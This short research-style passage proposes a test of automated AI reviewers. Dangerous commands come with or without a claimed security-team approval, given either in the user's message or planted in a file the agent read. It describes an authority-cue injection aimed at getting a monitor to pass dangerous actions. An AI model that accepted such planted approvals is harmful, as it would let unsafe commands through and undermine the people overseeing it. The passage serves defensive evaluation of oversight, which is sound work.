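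Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for research on how to verify oversight that developers delegate to AI systems. In a simple test of authority cues, researchers could give an automated reviewer the same dangerous commands with and without a user message saying that the security team had approved them, then repeat the test with the claim in a file that the agent had read. A good reviewer would ignore the claim in the file and check whether the approval in the user's message covered the specific action.
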